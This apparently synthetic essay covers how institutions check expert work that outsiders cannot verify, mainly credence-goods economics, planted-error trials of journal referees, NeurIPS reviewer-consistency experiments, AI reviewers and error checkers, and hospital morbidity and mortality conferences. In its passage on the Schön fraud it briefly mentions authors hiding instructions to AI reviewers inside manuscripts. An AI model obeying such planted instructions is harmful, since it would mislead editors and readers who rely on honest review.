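# How institutions have overseen experts whose work outsiders cannot check

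## What does it mean to oversee work that one cannot check?

Overseeing experts means having someone judge their work on behalf of people who cannot judge it themselves. Patients, investors, readers of scientific journals and governments all depend on this oversight, because they use work that takes years of training to assess. Suppose a surgeon diagnoses appendicitis in a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen and removes the appendix. The patient recovers and knows that the pain has gone, but not whether the appendix was diseased. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) points out that a patient who has lost a healthy appendix is in the same condition afterwards as one who has lost an inflamed appendix.

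Surgeons sometimes remove healthy appendices. An older news report, Scientific American's *Misdiagnoses of Appendicitis on the Rise*, gave an estimate of 40,000 a year in the United States. Most adult patients there now have a scan first, and Skeptical Scalpel (2017), a surgeon who blogs under that name, wrote that fewer than 5% of removed appendices were healthy in most American and Dutch studies. *The fate of the negative appendix* (Chang, Hogle and Welling, 1973) found significant complications among patients whose appendix proved normal. Surgeons' error rates are known only because someone examines the organs after the operation. Even the surgeon may not know during the operation, since many appendices that look normal turn out to be inflamed under the microscope (Skeptical Scalpel, 2017). The patient therefore depends on a second expert for the answer, and has to take that expert's word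 as well.

Four institutions have left long records of using experts as checkers, who judge other experts' work for people who cannot. In journal peer review, editors ask researchers in the same field, called referees, to judge a manuscript before they publish it. At hospital morbidity and mortality conferences, doctors meet regularly in private to discuss deaths and complications among their own patients. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by US law in 2002, inspects the work of the auditors who vouch for the accounts of listed companies. In the US nuclear weapons laboratories, rival designers review one another's warhead designs, and since 1992 they have done so without test explosions.

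### Credence goods

Economists call services like the appendix operation credence goods, meaning that the buyer cannot judge their quality even after receiving them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that a buyer can judge by inspection from those a buyer can judge only by use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes and wine as the respective examples. Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods as a third category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*.

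A customer can usually tell afterwards whether a service was enough to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary, according to *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020). It also costs less for one firm to diagnose and repair in a single visit, so the person who decides what the customer needs profits from the decision.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways an expert can cheat a customer who cannot check the work. The expert may do too little (undertreatment), do more than the problem requires (overtreatment), or do the cheap job and bill for the expensive one (overcharging). In the paper's example of a dishonest garage, if customers pay only when the car runs, the garage gains nothing from undertreatment. If those customers also cannot see what the mechanic did, the garage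 will make the small repair and charge for the large one, because doing the large one would add to its costs. If they demand the old parts back, overcharging stops, but the garage then has a reason to replace sound parts. A check on one kind of cheating can thus lead the expert to cheat in a way the check does not detect, so a fall in detected overcharging would be weak evidence that the garage had become honest.

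Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study which found that an ordinary person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. This suggests overtreatment, though doctors may also be healthier or keener to avoid surgery. In a cleaner test, reported in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent one patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28% recommended treatment. According to The Journalist's Resource, the patient was a man in his twenties with a superficial cavity in one tooth, which Swiss guidelines advise dentists to leave unfilled and check again in a year. An earlier version of the paper, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), reported significantly more overtreatment among dentists with gaps in their appointment books. This suggests that financial incentives, as well as honest disagreement,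 contribute to overtreatment, although it cannot establish any one dentist's motive.

Economists disagree about how far competition can stop experts from cheating their customers. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers have an incentive to set prices that make honesty profitable, provided that customers are alike, that it is much cheaper to have the same expert diagnose and treat, and that customers can either verify the treatment or claim redress when it fails. Chiu and Karni let customers differ in patience and in the cost of seeking a second opinion, and find no equilibrium free of fraud. Competition can even favour dishonest sellers. Diwan, Eliason and colleagues (2026) found in *Competition and Fraud in Health Care* that when Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, moved from regulated prices to competitive bidding, fraudulent firms had lower costs and gained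 market share while legitimate firms left.

### Trusting an expert

Ten years before the term "credence good" appeared, the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why medicine does not behave like an ordinary market. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), he argued that patients mostly buy information from doctors, and that a patient who knew enough to value the information would already have it. This gap in knowledge would not matter to patients if they had insurance contracts under which they paid only according to how much they benefited. Such contracts hardly exist, so patients rely instead on a general belief in the doctor's ability, a professional duty to put the patient first, and licences that keep untrained people from practising.

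Arrow concluded more broadly that when markets fail in this way, other social institutions tend to grow up and partly fill the gap. He mentioned weapons procurement as another field in which great risk had forced changes in normal market relations. He did not claim that the substitutes always work. In a footnote, he reported a colleague's objection that licensing guarantees a doctor's training but not the doctor's performance in later years, as medicine changes. Checking the work itself, case by case, is an attempt to assess that later performance.

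Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it can be reasonable to believe something on the word of an expert whose evidence one cannot follow. A layperson who has good reason to think the expert has done the necessary inquiry has good reason to hold the belief, and would usually do worse by working it out alone. The layperson may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good. A layperson who asks a second expert about the first is still dependent, because they must then trust the second. Experts are in much the same position within their own fields. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

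Hardwig allowed that a layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for peers or is giving way to pressure from the rest of the field. He thought such faults matter less among experts themselves, because "they will be found out." Every system of expert checking rests on this assumption, but Hardwig offered no evidence for it.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered the harder case in which two experts disagree and a layperson must choose between them. He listed five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record. Arguments are of limited help. A listener who cannot assess the premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, but a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

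A deeper problem with counting how many experts agree is that a second opinion adds nothing, however competent the second expert, if that expert would be equally likely to agree whether the first was right or wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand disciples add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The layperson needs some reason to think that the second expert could have caught the first one's mistake, perhaps by running a separate experiment or critically examining the first expert's reasons.

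An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports paid for by drug companies. But comparing interests helps only if some expert has none, and Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a layperson should do when every available expert may have something to gain.

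Goldman thought an expert's track record was perhaps the best evidence of all, because claims that only experts can assess today may become plain to everyone later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Some philosophers do not accept that such methods help a layperson much, and *No Trespassing!*, a reply to Goldman, argues for abandoning the problem altogether. But an institution is better placed than a lone patient or juror, because it can choose checkers who form their opinions independently, and it can keep records that a juror has no time to collect.

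### Collusion, groupthink and shared blind spots

Suppose three surgeons review the appendix case at a closed meeting and none of them objects. The first saw from the notes that the operation was unnecessary, but kept quiet because the surgeon who performed it will be reviewing his cases next month. This is collusion, an open or tacit understanding by which a checker goes easy on someone in return for some benefit. The second had a doubt but talked herself out of it as the others approved the case. This is groupthink, the loss of critical judgement in a group whose members want to agree. The third had the same teachers as the operating surgeon, learned from them to treat a certain symptom as proof of appendicitis, and would have approved the case even if he had read it alone. He and the operating surgeon have a shared blind spot, an error that several checkers miss for the same reason, whether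 or not they feel pressure to agree.

The three silences look alike from outside, but the main reason to distinguish them is that they need different remedies. Removing the benefit of staying silent, for instance by bringing in a reviewer from another hospital whom the surgeon will never have to face, should make the colluder more willing to speak. Asking for written opinions before the meeting should bring out doubts that the group would have suppressed. Neither measure helps with a shared blind spot, which requires a checker with different training or a different method. More expertise of the same sort may not be enough, since Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to similar cognitive biases as novices.

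A checker can have a conflict of interest without colluding. Goldman observes that interests can distort sincere opinions, and a checker can honestly persuade himself that a client's work is sound without making a bargain with anyone. In practice the two categories also overlap. A habit of going easy on colleagues may begin as an exchange of favours and become, a generation later, a sincere inability to see what they do wrong.

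### What a finding rate measures

Overseers usually publish, or at least possess, one number: the share of checked work in which the checker recorded a serious error. Call this the finding rate. It is the product of three quantities:

finding rate = (share of work with a serious error) × (chance that the checker notices it) × (chance that the checker records it once noticed)

Suppose that 30% of the work contains a serious error, that checkers notice half of these errors (the detection rate), and that they record 80% of what they notice. The finding rate is then 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.12, or 12%. If it falls to 6% the following year, the experts may have improved, but the rate would also halve if checkers noticed only 25% of the errors or recorded only 40% of what they noticed.

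| What changed | Share with a serious error | Chance of noticing | Chance of recording | Finding rate | Flawed items with no error recorded, per 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 12% | 18 |
| Experts make fewer errors | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6% | 9 |
| Checkers notice less | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 6% | 24 |
| Checkers record less | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 6% | 24 |

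The headline figure is the same in all three cases, but the public's exposure to unrecorded errors halves in one and rises by a third in the other two. The fall in US audit deficiencies in 2025 is ambiguous in the same way.

Collusion mostly lowers the chance that a checker will record an error, although a checker who has agreed not to look will also notice less. A shared blind spot lowers the chance of noticing, and groupthink can lower either chance. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which sometimes inflate the finding rate, and how work is selected for checking. Inspectors who pick the riskiest work will find more errors than they would in a random sample. If there are no false alarms, a finding rate of 12% shows that at least 12% of the checked work was flawed, but it sets no upper limit.

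### Four ways to test a checker

To separate the terms, an overseer needs evidence from outside the checker's own reports. One method is to insert known mistakes into a piece of work, pass it to checkers in the ordinary way, and count how many they report. The share reported gives the chance of noticing multiplied by the chance of recording, and confidential interviews afterwards can help separate the two. The dentists' test patient had a sound mouth, so that test measured false alarms instead. Planted errors do not show how many real errors there are. They may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and checkers who suspect a test may try harder than usual. Above all, an overseer cannot plant a kind of mistake that nobody yet recognises, so the test will miss any blind spot shared by the whole field.

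Two independent reviews of the same work can be used to estimate how many errors it contains, including those that both reviewers missed. Suppose two inspectors check the same batch of files without conferring. Each reports 20 flawed files, and 8 files appear on both lists. The first inspector has caught 8 of the second's 20, or 40%. If the first inspector's 20 files are about 40% of all the flawed ones, the batch contains roughly 50, of which the two inspectors together have reported only 32. This estimate is valid only if a file missed by one inspector is no more likely to be missed by the other. If another 30 files contain an error that neither inspector has learned to recognize, the lists do not change, and the estimate remains 50 when the true number is 80. Comparing the lists also cannot show whether an inspector failed to notice a flawed file or noticed it and let it pass.

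Comparison with an independently kept record is better suited to that last question. A hospital's pathology laboratory reports on removed appendices whether or not the surgeons bring the cases to their conference, so comparing the laboratory's list of normal appendices with the conference's list shows which cases the surgeons left out. If they could not have overlooked an event, such as a death on the ward, its omission must come from the choice of cases or from poor record-keeping. But the laboratory's list does not show whether the surgeons made a mistake. A normal appendix may follow from a careless diagnosis or from a reasonable decision to operate on an uncertain one, and it takes another expert to tell which. The record must also be independent in practice. If the surgeons decide which specimens go to the laboratory, both lists will omit the same cases.

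Later outcomes, such as deaths, bankruptcies or test explosions, can expose an error that every checker missed, even one that the whole profession would have missed. They are the nearest thing to Goldman's eclipse. But outcomes are often only weakly related to whether the expert made an error. A sound company can fail in a bad year, a badly audited one can survive in a good year, and, in an example from Emons, a wisdom tooth may start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. Outcomes can also take years to appear, and by then the checker may have approved a lot of similar work. Finally, they reveal too little treatment more readily than too much, because an illness tends to persist if the treatment was insufficient, whereas a patient's recovery from an unnecessary operation does not show that the operation was unnecessary.

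## How many errors do journal referees catch?

When researchers have planted serious errors in manuscripts and sent them to journal referees, the average referee has reported between a quarter and a third of the errors. There have been only a few of these trials, mostly with medical papers. They are still better evidence of how many errors referees catch than a journal's rejection rate is, because editors also reject sound papers that they find dull or better suited to another journal.

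### What an editor and referees do

An editor first reads the manuscript and either rejects it or sends it to two or three referees, who usually work unpaid and whose names the author does not learn. Each referee reads the manuscript alone, writes a report on its faults, and recommends accepting, revising or rejecting it. The editor weighs the reports and decides. If the editor wants changes, the author revises the paper and answers the objections, and the same referees may read it again. Referees for the British Medical Journal (BMJ) took just under two hours per paper in a trial summarised in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

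Referees read a finished account of the research, but they rarely receive the underlying data or computer code, and they do not repeat the experiment. They can judge whether the conclusions follow from the reported results, but they mostly have to take those results on trust. They may not check everything in the paper either. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, referees papers much as a journal does. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the conference's 2021 review form. The description of one option reviewers could choose, "fairly confident", included the statement that the reviewer had not carefully checked the mathematics.

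Refereeing is newer than the scientific journal, though many scientists believe the two are equally old. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traces this belief to a 1971 sociology paper that misread the early records of the Royal Society of London. Henry Oldenburg, who founded the society's journal in 1665, decided largely by himself what to print. Written reports date from 1831, when the polymath William Whewell proposed that two Fellows of the society should report publicly on each paper. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock took the first paper, and disagreed so strongly that they struggled to write a report both would sign. The society continued the reports but made them confidential. The reports were mainly meant to warn the society of anything embarrassing, and referees did not necessarily have to decide whether the findings were true.

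Refereeing remained optional for another century. *Nature* relied on its own staff well into the twentieth century, and in 1936 Albert Einstein withdrew a paper from an American journal because the editor had shown it to a referee. According to Baldwin, refereeing became a mark of sound science in the United States in the 1970s, when members of Congress attacked the government's research grants as frivolous and scientists replied that only their peers could judge such work. *Peer review* (2016), a summary of the historian Alex Csiszar's work from the Harvard Department of the History of Science, links earlier turning points in refereeing to times when the public status of science was being renegotiated. By the 1990s nearly all journals used referees, but hardly anyone had measured how many errors they caught. *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* cites a 2003 review by Cochrane, an organisation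 that assesses medical evidence. The review found little evidence that refereeing ensures the quality of biomedical research.

### Planted errors

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues published *Who reviews the reviewers?*, a test of every referee for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They wrote a paper about a fictitious trial of a heart drug as a treatment for migraine, with 10 major and 13 minor deliberate errors. Of the 262 referees, 203 sent in a review. Those who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revision 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance 17%. About two-thirds of the referees missed that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results.

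In the same year, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the BMJ had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. No referee found more than five, and 16% found none.

The largest trial was also at the BMJ. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues recruited 609 referees. They took three published reports of medical trials, disguised them, added nine major and five minor errors to each, and sent them to the referees one at a time over several months. Between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each report, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that referees found on average 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers.

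| Trial | Reviews received | Serious errors planted | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 203 | 10 | about 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | 221 | 8 | about 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, 2008 | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 per paper | 29% to 33% |

Some referees probably stopped listing faults once they had found enough to reject the paper, so they may have noticed more than they wrote down. But this cannot explain why other referees did not recommend rejection, and those referees found fewer errors. In the BMJ trial, over 60% of the referees who rejected a paper had spotted that its authors had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

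The participants were also volunteers, and most knew they were in a study. A few looked up the original articles and realised that someone had altered the versions they were reviewing, which made them search harder. But one of Godlee's five groups received the paper in the usual way and did not know about the study, and the groups did not differ significantly. Referees seem to miss real errors about as often as planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real trial reports in which referees identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in reporting.

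An editor normally has more than one referee. If each independently has a 30% chance of catching any given error, three referees together will catch about 66% of errors (1 − 0.7³). But some errors are much easier to spot than others. Suppose every referee has a 60% chance of catching each of the easier half and no chance of catching the rest. The average referee still catches 30%, but three referees now catch only 47%, and even a hundred could not catch more than half. The BMJ results look more like the second case than the first. In all three papers, referees caught the biased assignment of patients more often than any other error, and they were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

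### Training and blinding

Schroter and colleagues ran a trial to test whether training helps referees catch errors. One group of referees attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-study package, and a third had no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the untrained referees found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-study group 3.14. By the third paper, about six months after the training, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for differences between the groups at the start.

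Other studies suggest that short courses have little benefit, if any. A later Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve referees' ability to detect errors. Long experience does not reliably predict good reviews either. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews with the backgrounds of the 306 reviewers, and found that neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted a good review. However, Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that found better reviews from people with extended training in statistics and epidemiology, so longer courses may be more effective.

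Another proposal, known as blinding, is to hide the authors' names from the referee. An early trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), found that blinding raised the rated quality of reviews from 3.1 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. Larger trials later found no benefit. Godlee's referees found about two errors whether or not they knew the authors' names, and whether or not they had to sign their reports. Blinding and signing are meant to reduce favouritism and carelessness. Neither changed the number of errors found, which suggests that the referees mostly failed to notice the errors, rather than leaving them out of their reports to spare the authors.

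### Two committees for one paper

Conferences and journals also ask referees whether a paper is good enough to publish. NeurIPS has twice measured how much the answer depends on who the referees are. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for 166 papers. Both committees accepted 22 papers and rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

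The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If both had chosen at random while accepting the same share of papers, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Again, the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The two experiments show no sign that reviewing became more arbitrary as the conference grew, although many researchers thought it had.

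Many papers have no single correct verdict, so two committees can disagree without either being wrong. If every paper did have one correct verdict, each disagreement would contain one wrong decision, and at least 203 of the 1,764 decisions in 2021 (11.5%) would have been wrong. When the organisers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, 48% of those who replied said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way, 45% stood by their own decision, and 7% thought the other committee had been right. In 2014, about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for generally harsh or lenient reviewers, came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

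Only some of the disagreements arose because one committee had found a faulty proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The conference normally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, but in 2021 it rejected four such papers for flaws it considered fatal. The share of papers in which a committee overlooks a fatal flaw could therefore be lower than the 23% disagreement rate, or higher, since both committees may have overlooked the same flaw.

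The 2021 committees also flagged papers for ethical concerns. One flagged 23 and the other 22, with only 3 in common. If both committees were looking for the same thing, the two-list method described earlier would put the true number at about 170 (23 × 22 ÷ 3), and each committee would have missed most of them. But the organisers report that reviewers were unsure which papers to flag, and people with different ideas of what counts as an ethical problem will flag different papers even if they overlook nothing.

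Agreement between reviewers would not prove that they are accurate. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting their references, so they always agree but their decisions are worthless. They argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes anyway, some variety may be better, because it stops the same kind of good paper from being rejected everywhere.

### A fraud that passed review

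Referees find it harder to catch invented results, because a made-up graph can be consistent with the text around it. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, published a series of spectacular findings between 1998 and 2002, among them a transistor made from a single layer of organic molecules. The papers passed review at *Science*, *Nature* and leading physics journals. Laboratories around the world tried and failed to reproduce the results. This raised doubts but did not prove the results false, since a laboratory may lack the skill to repeat a delicate experiment.

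In the spring of 2002, physicists at other institutions noticed that Schön's graphs from supposedly different experiments were identical, even in their random noise, which would differ between two real experiments. Bell Labs asked a committee of outside scientists, chaired by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, to investigate. The committee requested Schön's raw data and learned that he had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of the original files. In September 2002 the committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined. Bell Labs dismissed Schön, and *Science* and *Nature* later withdrew a total of 15 of his papers.

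Comparing Schön's papers with one another, and then demanding the records behind them, exposed the fraud. To catch it, a referee with one manuscript and two hours would have had to compare its graphs with those in his earlier articles, and had no reason to do so. *Science* also published two fraudulent papers by the stem-cell researcher Hwang Woo-suk after they had passed review. Schön got through review without manipulating the process, but some authors invent referees or hide instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts.

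### Better papers and fewer weak ones

Defenders of refereeing reply that a count of missed errors leaves out most of what referees do, which is to improve good papers and keep out bad ones. The best-known evidence of improvement is a 1994 study in which Steven Goodman and colleagues compared 111 manuscripts accepted by the *Annals of Internal Medicine* with the versions the journal printed. Assessors who did not know the study's purpose rated 34 aspects of each version, and all but one improved. Some of the largest gains were in how authors discussed the limits of their work and how far they generalised from it. The journal's editors also worked on these papers, so the study cannot show how much of the gain was due to the referees.

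There is better evidence that referees can recognise a weak paper without finding most of its faults. In the BMJ trial, 76% of the untrained referees recommended rejecting the second test paper, although they had found fewer than a quarter of its major errors. Two or three errors are enough to justify rejecting a paper that bad. A paper that is sound except for one fatal mistake is more likely to be wrongly accepted. A referee with an independent 30% chance of catching each error would find at least one of nine errors 96% of the time, but would miss a single error 70% of the time.

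Cortes and Lawrence also tested the review process by counting how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions after seven years. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations. Among the rejected papers that could be traced, the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is perfect). They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure, since researchers also cite papers because they are fashionable. The accepted papers also had a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, one rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

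### Referees who use AI

Machine learning conferences now have far more papers to review than they did at the time of the first NeurIPS experiment. Submissions to ICLR, another large conference in the field, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, and many of its reviewers now use AI. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI wrote about 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews outright, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). The practice extends beyond computer science. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) lists an estimate that AI wrote about 12% of reviews at the journal *Nature Communications* in 2025, compared with almost none before 2022.

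Estimates of how many reviews AI wrote depend heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's detector classified 24% of the reviews as written by AI and 32% as human reviews that AI had polished, while the other put the shares at 5% and 61%. They differ almost fivefold on how many reviews AI wrote outright, but much less on how many it had some part in (56% and 66%). *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns that simply dividing reviews into human and AI-written hides the many in which a person made the scientific judgements and AI tidied the prose. Detectors also cannot establish whether the referee read the paper, which is what matters for catching errors. If three referees each give the manuscript to the same model and pass on its answer, the editor may in effect have only one opinion.

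AI can also help referees without replacing them. At ICLR 2025, Nitya Thakkar, James Zou and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which a system of language models read more than 20,000 human reviews and suggested improvements, for instance where a criticism was vague or the paper already answered it. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and the revised reviews were longer and more informative. The trial, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026, measured the quality of the reviews but not how many errors in the papers the reviewers caught.

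### AI that looks for errors

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker built from OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers published by NeurIPS, ICLR and a machine-learning journal. One copy of the model searched each paper for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculations, and a second copy tried to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of the papers.

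The researchers examined 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83%) as real mistakes. They judged that 86 of these might change a result or mislead a reader; the rest were minor. The researchers also planted 90 errors in their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes (4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60), all of which had survived review. This does not give the referees' detection rate, because nobody counted the mistakes that referees had caught before publication.

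Flagged mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. This rise is easier to interpret than usual because the same model checked every year's papers with the same instructions. The rise persisted when the model read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices do not fully explain it. However, newer papers may contain mistakes that the model detects more easily.

A checker that flags nearly every paper is of little use unless someone can tell which flags matter. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes a test in which three freely available models checked articles from eight journals for "clear errors". One reported them in almost every article, and another in over 90% of the articles from six of the journals. The paper takes these results as a sign that the models cannot judge whether a journal should withdraw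 an article. Bianchi and colleagues' results suggest that many of those articles may well have contained some error, but a yes-or-no answer does not distinguish a mislabelled table from an invalid conclusion.

In a broader test, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers and gave the papers to 12 AI reviewers. On astrophysics papers, the best reviewer caught 71% of the errors. The researchers had built it themselves, and it looks up cited papers and runs code to check calculations. On machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81%. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10% on the unaltered papers, and the false alarms were mainly mistaken objections to the mathematics.

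The choice of model mattered most. When asked in one sentence to write a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. With detailed instructions, Gemini's share rose to 37%. Two small models trained specifically to review papers caught less than 3%. An editor who is told only that "an AI" checked a manuscript therefore learns very little about how thorough the check was. Averages also hide the types of error that weaker models miss. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two open models were tested on 145 planted errors between them, and neither caught any errors in which the text reversed the direction of a trend.

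The best of these systems caught more than twice the share of errors that the BMJ's referees did, but the tests differed. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors that a reader can pin to one place in the paper, such as a flipped sign or a misquoted source. The BMJ papers had flaws in the design of a medical trial, which may require a referee to notice that something is missing. No human referees took the AI test. Software could compare a new graph with every earlier one by the same author far more easily than a referee can. That comparison exposed Schön, but neither Bianchi's team nor Zubeldia's tested software on it.

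## What do hospital morbidity and mortality conferences reveal, and what do they leave out?

Doctors at a morbidity and mortality conference discuss cases they already know went badly and decide whether someone's mistake was the cause. They can read the patient's records and question the doctor who gave the treatment, which puts them in a much better position than most journal referees, who have to find out whether anything is wrong with a paper in the first place. But they can only discuss the cases that reach the meeting. Researchers who compared two American surgical departments' conferences with independently kept records found that the conferences had missed at least three-quarters of the complications.

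### Codman's end results

Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, wanted hospitals to follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked, and to ask why if it had not. Donabedian (1989), in *The End Results of Health Care*, describes how this "end result idea" became the obsession of Codman's life. According to Codman (1918), in *A Study in Hospital Efficiency*, each patient was to have a card listing the symptoms, the diagnosis on which the doctor had acted, the treatment, any complications, the final diagnosis, and the patient's condition each year afterwards. A committee of trustees, managers and doctors would then look for the cause of each failure. Codman's codes for these causes covered errors of skill, judgement, diagnosis, and care or equipment, as well as incurable disease, patients' refusal of treatment, and accidents that nobody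 knew how to prevent.

Codman meant the cards to let laypeople oversee surgeons. A trustee who could not say why an operation had failed could still see from the card that the patient was no better and insist that someone investigate. Codman complained that trustees had their hospitals' financial accounts audited but never checked the results of treatment.

In 1911 Codman opened his own small hospital, and he later published the outcomes of all 337 patients treated there in its first five years. The first was a man of 35 with a suspected ulcer. Codman operated, found no ulcer, and removed a normal appendix. The man was well three years later, but his card still showed the mistake because it listed the diagnosis made before the operation alongside the surgical findings. Codman marked the case as an error of diagnosis. *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), a review in a British journal,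 described this as the only published hospital record of its kind known to the reviewer. Codman conceded that readers had only his word for its accuracy, but argued that publicity discouraged him from deceiving them, while the big hospitals' privacy encouraged deception.

Few of Codman's colleagues wanted this kind of scrutiny. *The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference* (Russell, 2025) describes a public meeting in January 1915 at which he unveiled a cartoon of Boston's doctors getting rich on the golden eggs of a goose with its head in the sand. Many in the audience walked out, and the local medical society asked him to resign as chair of its surgical section. The American College of Surgeons' first hospital standards, issued in 1917, left out the analysis of outcomes that Codman had called for as chair of the committee responsible.

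Russell traces the conference to a committee of anaesthetists that the Philadelphia County Medical Society set up in 1935. Members voluntarily presented their own cases, mostly deaths soon after surgery, for colleagues to judge in a meeting of doctors. Codman, by contrast, had judged his own cases and reported to the public. American hospitals adopted the Philadelphia model. Since 1983 the body that accredits residency programmes, which train qualified doctors as specialists, has required them to hold such conferences. It expects surgical departments to meet weekly but sets no frequency for most other specialties, according to *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Xiong, Johnson and colleagues, 2016).

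### How a case reaches the meeting

A recent case at the University of Michigan shows what a conference can do. A patient in the ear, nose and throat department was not receiving the treatment a doctor had ordered to prevent blood clots. *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* (Dermody, Thorne and Morrison, 2025) describes the case and the department's procedure.

Senior doctors and residents submit cases to the department, which asks for all complications, deaths within 90 days of surgery, unplanned returns to the hospital or operating room within 30 days, and near misses. The doctors in charge of quality then choose cases in which care departed from accepted practice or from which others could learn. The resident or fellow (a more advanced trainee) most closely involved presents the case in ten minutes, using a standard set of slides that covers what happened,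 what may have contributed, the apparent cause, the relevant research and what the department should do. A moderator then leads five minutes of discussion. The department usually discusses three cases at its monthly meeting, and it keeps a database of cases that call for a change in how the hospital works.

In the blood-clot case, the doctor had entered the order while the patient was still in the surgical area, and the hospital's software had dropped it when the patient moved to a ward. Residents had known about this fault for years and had worked around it. The conference brought it to people who could fix it, and within two weeks the hospital had corrected the software for all patients.

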